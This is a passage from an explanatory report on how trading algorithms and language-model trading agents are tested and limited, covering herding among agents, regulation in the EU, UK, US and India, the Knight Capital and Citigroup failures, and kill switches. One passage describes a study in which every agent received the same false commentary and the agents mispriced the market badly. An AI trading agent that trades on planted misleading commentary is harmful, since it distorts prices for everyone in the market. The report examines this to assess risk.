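Even with real orders, a test on a $10,000 account provides almost no evidence about capacity. In the earlier capacity example, where the predicted rise was 30 basis points, a $10,000 order would cost about 1.3 basis points in impact and earn $29, but a $10 million order would cost about 42 basis points and lose roughly $12,000.

Short trials also tend to miss rare events. If a severe market breakdown happens once every five years on average, a 21-day trial has about a 1% chance of including one. The agents on DXAP were poorly prepared for such an event, because their median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. At that leverage, a 20% price move against a position wipes out the money behind it.

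Barton and colleagues found that only 3.2% of 6,400 closed positions ended in liquidation, meaning the system forcibly closed them after heavy losses. Those positions accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. A trial too short to include many liquidations would make the same agents look much safer.

### Thousands of agents on one model

DX Terminal Pro provides some evidence of what happens when thousands of similar agents trade together, which a trial with six accounts can't show. Of its 3,454 active accounts, 1,544 bought the same token within an hour on March 1. In another token, 438 sales came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

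Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That could easily happen without any account reacting to another, because the accounts made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, an average of nearly 100 every ten minutes.

The accounts' portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. But the platform periodically eliminated the weakest token, and having fewer tokens to choose from could by itself have made the portfolios converge.

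The same model can make different trades when it sees the same situation again. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same market situations three times each and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two versions of Qwen3.7 changed theirs in 90% to 95%. If all agents received the same prompt, a market of Claude Fable 5 agents would therefore probably contain more identical trades than a market of Qwen3.7 agents. The Qwen3.7 models chose about as well as Claude Fable 5 despite being less consistent.

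The software around the model can also push agents towards the same trades. DXAP showed its agents the three coins that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three most heavily traded. The agents bought the third-ranked riser about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were in similar market conditions. This is the study's best causal evidence, and it means agents on different models could still crowd into the same coins if they used the same platform.

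Different language models can respond alike to the same market situations. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared the remaining parts across models. These were more strongly correlated between two models when both scored well on general tests of ability. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

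If *N* agents have leftover trades with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ]

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the leftover trades of 1,000 agents would cancel out no better than those of two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

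The link with ability is less certain than the reported p-values of 0.001 or lower suggest. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. The leftover trades also include responses to price trends and analysts' opinions, which every model saw, so some of the correlation may reflect sensible reactions to the same information.

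Agents that trade alike can make prices more accurate when their information is good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and prices stayed closer to the true value as the models' share grew. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually kept prices near the true value in experiments where human traders tend to create bubbles. The models' final portfolio values varied less than people's.

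The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This was a harsh test, because all eight comments in each round told the agents to trade on the lower value, and the market had no other informed traders who could have profited by correcting the price.

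None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing a model. The accounts on DX Terminal Pro used the same model, but they could also trade only the same 12 tokens, had similar prompts, and in some cases may have had similar instructions from their owners. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, is cited by Xu and colleagues as identifying shared models and data as possible causes of correlated trading and customization as a possible remedy. A platform could test the effect of a shared model by randomly assigning several models to its accounts, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether accounts with the same model traded together more often than accounts with different ones.

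## How trading algorithms are tested and limited

A trading algorithm usually needs approval before it sends its first real order. In the EU and the UK, the firm that will use the algorithm approves it. In India, stock exchanges approve the algorithms that brokers offer to the public. The main US rule requires brokers to filter orders but does not require anyone to test the strategy behind them. These rules are much more specific about orders and computer systems than about how other traders will respond to the algorithm.

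### Who tests, and against what

The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the current UK text is in the Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. Under that text, a firm must have a method for testing each algorithm before release and after any substantial update, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The method must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests away from its live systems and also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's matching engine.

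Whether an algorithm contributes to disorderly trading depends on what other traders do, so in principle the duty covers their reactions. But the articles on testing do not require firms to simulate those reactions, so a firm could apparently comply with them by running the algorithm on market data from a past crisis.

In the annual stress test, a firm must run its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the previous six months. The test checks whether the computers can keep up, but not what happens to prices. It may not be a severe test of the computers either. During the Flash Crash, E-mini volume ran at about seven times its normal rate for 20 minutes. A firm whose recent peak was three times normal would test at only six times normal.

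In non-binding guidance issued in February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), suggested that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they retrain a machine-learning component or enter a new market. It also warned that small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. For example, suppose a firm retests only after a change of 10% or more, and each monthly recalibration makes the algorithm's orders 5% larger. After a year, the orders are about 80% larger, but no single change was big enough to require a retest.

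In the US, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, six months after the Flash Crash. Erroneous orders were one of the main reasons for the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an inappropriate price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule, but the certification doesn't cover the algorithms themselves. The eCFR's *Title 17*, the online edition of the code, still listed the rule in July 2026.

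India gives the exchange a larger role. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires a broker to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers to customers, and its approval for every change. Exchanges must set a testing procedure that includes simulation, and must be able to shut off any single algorithm's orders. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second. If customers can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed report on it. After several delays, SEBI (2025) set April 1, 2026 as the date the framework would start applying to all brokers.

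The circular does not specify whether simulated traders should react to the algorithm, but it requires every order to carry an identifier for the algorithm that produced it. If 5,000 customers run the same program, the exchange can use the identifier to add up their orders, which no single customer could do. But two different programs that trade on the same signal would have different identifiers.

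| Rules | Who tests | Against what | Are other traders' reactions covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | The trading firm | Intended behaviour, exchange systems, stressed and disorderly markets | In principle, but the test market need not react |
| Rule 15c3-5 (US) | The broker reviews its own controls; nobody has to test the strategy | Credit, capital, price and size limits | No |
| SEBI framework (India) | The exchange | The exchange's own procedure, including simulation | Only if the exchange's simulation includes them |

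### What the UK regulator found in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply RTS 6. The regulator read the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met with firms.

The ten firms did better on order limits than on testing. All had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some ran unsophisticated simulations or appeared to consider too few market scenarios. Some tested their algorithms without a written testing policy. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand well how those algorithms had been developed. Some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. A 2018 review had already found that firms needed to document their testing better.

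The firms also defined stressed markets differently. Some replayed historical crises, some invented scenarios, and some did both. The FCA praised firms that quickly added each new crisis to their test data. This is sensible, but it has the same limitation as any test that replays past data.

The FCA didn't publish how many firms had each weakness. It required two of the firms to give formal assurances of improvement, called attestations, according to its response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review also gives no figures on how often algorithms malfunctioned after release, so although it is good evidence that the quality of testing varies, it doesn't show how many failures better testing would prevent.

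### Guidance on AI agents in 2026

Brokers began offering AI agents before regulators had written rules for them. At least ten brokers and software suppliers connected agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November 2026, covers agents throughout financial services. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when an outside company supplies the agent. Firms have to understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would contain them, including under stress. Albu mentions no specific test for trading agents. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance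 for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* that Hong Kong's securities regulator was also preparing guidance in November.

Some trading firms use AI to generate a signal and a conventional program to turn the signal into orders. In its briefing, ESMA expects these firms to allow for the AI's behaviour when they set order limits. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. AI trading systems are not currently classed as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, so they don't need the conformity assessments required for that category, though the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

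Foster and Sherman (2026), with five other members of Congress, wrote to the SEC about brokers that let customers connect outside agents to their accounts. Disclosures for these services have said that the broker may not control, supervise or audit the agents. The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had required limits on order size or positions, and whether it had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would trade alike. The letter contains no evidence that such herding has already caused harm.

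Agents built on language models are harder to test than older algorithms because the models are random. Suppose an agent places an absurdly large order in one of every 1,000 decisions. A test of 300 independent decisions has a 74% chance of missing the fault. A separate program that rejects all orders above a fixed size would stop the order without anyone needing to predict what the model will do.

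### Claims about orders and claims about markets

"This system will never send an order above this size or outside this price range" is a claim about code. Let *q* be the size of an order, *p* its price and *r* a reference price, such as that of the last trade. The program passes the order on to the exchange only if

*q* ≤ *Q* and |*p* − *r*| ≤ *c* × *r*

With *Q* = 1,000 shares, *c* = 2% and a reference price of $100, the program lets through orders of up to 1,000 shares priced between $98 and $102. To prove the claim, an engineer has to show that the check works for every possible order and that no order can reach the exchange without passing through it. The proof requires no assumptions about other traders or the algorithm that generated the order.

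A limit on the total is only slightly harder. The program keeps a running sum *S* of everything it has sent and passes a new order of size *q* only if *S* + *q* is within the limit. The sum starts at zero and each order leaves it within the limit, so it can never exceed the limit.

Such a proof may not apply to the live system. If a firm runs four servers that each keep their own running total, the firm's combined total can reach four times the intended limit. If the price feed is out of date, the program will compare orders with the wrong reference price. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, has found weaknesses of this kind. Its *Market Access Rule* page lists firms that left certain types of order out of their price checks, firms that relied on several separate control systems without looking at the total, and firms that had no adequate procedure for approving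 temporary increases in a limit.

"This algorithm will not disrupt the market" is a different kind of claim. In the notation used earlier, the price path is *p*(*a*, *b*(*a*)), where *a* is the algorithm's orders and *b*(*a*) is what everyone else does in response. A proof would have to show that prices stay orderly for every response in some set *B*, and *B* is hard to choose. If it includes only responses in which market makers keep quoting prices, the proof may be easy, but it won't apply on a day when they stop. If it includes every buyer withdrawing as soon as the algorithm sells, no algorithm that ever sells anything can pass. Somebody has to choose a set between these extremes using evidence about how traders behave, and inspecting the code can't provide that evidence.

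### What one formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving a property of a program mathematically, with a computer checking every step. Mohit Garg and Suneel Sarswat did this for the program that matches buyers with sellers, in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022). They started with three properties that an exchange's matching process should have:

- After each instruction, no buy order left in the book has a price as high as any sell order left in the book.
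- Better-priced orders trade first, and at equal prices the earliest order trades first.
- The process does not create, lose or alter any orders or shares.

They proved that any two matching programs with these three properties will produce the same trades and leave the same orders waiting, given the same instructions. They then proved that a particular algorithm has the properties, and used a verified version of it to build a checker for exchanges' trading records. The checker is guaranteed to detect any trades that violate the properties.

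A regulator could use this result without trusting the exchange's programmers. However, the three properties only cover how the exchange handles the orders it receives, not whether enough people want to buy. When Accenture's shares traded at one cent in the Flash Crash, a buy order at one cent may well have been the best one left in the book. If so, a verified matching engine would have made the same trade.

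### Knight Capital, 2012

A limit is useful only if it is connected to the system that sends the orders. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician had failed to copy new code for Knight's order router to one of eight servers. The new code reused an old setting, which on that server switched on a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier. The function split customers' orders into smaller ones. After an earlier software change, it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more.

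Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling about 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the faulty function too.

Knight's failure was in software deployment. Its router executed orders for customers, and no backtest of a strategy would have revealed that one server had the wrong program on it.

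The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so no sensible limit on the size of a single order would have stopped Knight's trading, but a limit on its total positions would have. Those positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second to about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. If it had, the limit could have stopped the trading within about a second.

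To guard against this type of fault, RTS 6 now requires the system to disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person turns it back on. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the size of the original order, which it describes as a way to avoid loops.

### Blocks, overrides and kill switches

Limits also fail when traders can click past them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. According to the FCA's 2024 penalty notice, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to an algorithm. It sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the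 trader cancelled the order.

ESMA's 2026 guidance followed a review that EU regulators began after a price crash in Nordic shares. It requires firms to have hard blocks, which a trader can't override alone or avoid by splitting the order. It also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader but can be overridden.

The reference price matters as much as the limit itself. Suppose a check rejects any sell order priced more than 2% below the last trade, and an algorithm sells in small pieces, each priced 0.5% below the last trade. Every piece passes, and after 20 the price is down 9.5%. If the check instead measured from the price just before the first piece was sent, it would reject the fifth. FINRA lists this kind of fixed benchmark among effective practices, along with checks of an order's likely market impact. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure their orders' impact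 during the day and adjust their limits to match.

If the limits fail, the last defence is a kill switch. RTS 6 requires every firm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades, so using a kill switch at the end of Knight's 45 minutes would have left it with the same $6.65 billion of positions. Somebody also has to notice the problem and identify the program causing it. A firm that supplies many of the buy orders for a stock can make a fall worse by cancelling them, so RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, but it leaves market makers to work out how to do that during a crash.

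### When every firm stays within its limits

Suppose 20 firms use the better price check, which stops each of them from selling more than 2% below the price at which it started. The first firm sells until it has pushed the price down 2%, then stops. The second starts from the new price and does the same. By the time all 20 have finished, the price is 33% lower, although no firm has sent an order outside its limits.

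Limits on buyers can cause trouble too. Ten market makers that may each hold up to $20 million of a stock can absorb $200 million of selling. If investors want to sell $300 million, all ten reach their limits, and the sellers have to find other buyers for the last $100 million. A cautious regulator might respond by halving each firm's limit. Each firm would then be safer, but the sellers would have to find other buyers for $200 million instead of $100 million.

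The fast traders' inventory limits worked this way in the Flash Crash, when firms' separate safety pauses also removed buyers at the same time. A proof that each firm obeys its own limit would have been correct in each of these cases. A proof about the price would also have to account for the number of firms, the direction in which they are trading, and the demand from everyone else.

### The trading halts of August 24, 2015

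An exchange can limit a stock's price directly, without having to add up many firms' orders. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which they later replaced with limit up–limit down. This system sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes.

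On the morning of August 24, 2015, after sharp falls in Asian and European markets, this system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, according to a research note by SEC staff. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a portfolio of shares and trade like a single share. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, while the index was down about 5% at its lowest. A separate circuit breaker that stops the whole stock market did not take effect because the index had not fallen by 7%.

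Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had opened late or were halted, so traders could not be sure what a fund was worth and could not sell some of the shares to protect themselves. Staying out or bidding very low was sensible. When a fund hit its own price band, it stopped trading too, and the remaining arbitrageurs could no longer bring its price back into line.

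Each halt followed its rule and might have helped if it had been the only one. The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 affected a single contract, and buyers returned afterwards. In 2015, hundreds of pauses began and ended at different times in securities whose prices depend on one another. We can't tell how much of the damage the halts caused, because they were also a response to existing disorder. Exchanges later changed how they reopen stocks after a halt.

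Engineers could also completely verify the price band rule, which stops trading when a stock gets stuck at its band. The rule was triggered 1,278 times that morning, and a proof that it always stops trading would have held each time.

### Starting small and adding capital

No test before release can include real traders' reactions, so many firms release algorithms gradually. The FCA's review found that firms began with small pilot trades, studied them closely and expanded slowly. Some treated an established algorithm as new when they moved it to another market. RTS 6 supports this approach by requiring firms to set limits before release on orders, positions and the number of exchanges. After release, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time.

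The case for this approach is strong when costs grow smoothly. In the earlier capacity example, impact costs an average of 1.3 basis points on a $10,000 order, 4.2 on $100,000 and 13.3 on $1 million. Costs roughly triple with each tenfold increase in order size, so a firm that saw this pattern could predict about 42 basis points at $10 million. That is more than the 30 basis points it expects to earn, so it would stop before taking the loss.

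However, small trials are very slow to produce such measurements. In the Citigroup data from 2001 to 2003, a firm would have needed at least 500 orders to measure its average cost to within one basis point. The number of orders needed to measure a cost *C* to within a fraction *x* of its value is

*n* = 500 / (*xC*)²

where *C* is in basis points. To measure the cost of a $1 million order to within 10%, the firm needs about 280 orders, or 28 days at ten orders a day. To measure the cost of a $10,000 order equally well, it needs about 28,000, which would take 11 years. This assumes that random price movements affect small and large orders equally, and small orders that finish faster would be somewhat less noisy. Under the square-root law, *C*² grows in proportion to order size, so the total value the firm has to trade is the same in both cases, about $280 million. A pilot can be cheap or it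 can be informative about market impact, but it can't easily be both.

Extrapolation also fails if other traders respond only above some threshold. Rivals may not notice an algorithm that trades 0.1% of daily volume, but may learn to trade ahead of it at 2%. Funds with a leverage limit sell nothing until the price falls far enough to breach it, and then they sell a great deal. If an algorithm's orders never push the price that far during a year of pilot trading, the results will contain no sign of the danger. Trading costs will follow a smooth curve until the orders are large enough to trigger such a response.

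Gradual release works best when the firm counts every copy of the algorithm. If a platform caps each customer's agent at $1,000, 10,000 agents can still place $10 million of orders on the same side of the market without any of them exceeding its cap. The platform or the exchange would have to raise the combined total in stages and monitor how often the agents trade together.

Reducing capital is also harder than adding it. An algorithm that buys 2% of a stock's daily volume every day for 50 days never places a large order, but it ends up holding as many shares as normally trade in a day. If monitoring then reveals a problem and the firm tries to sell everything within a day, its sales would make up about half of that day's trading, a larger share than any earlier stage had tested.
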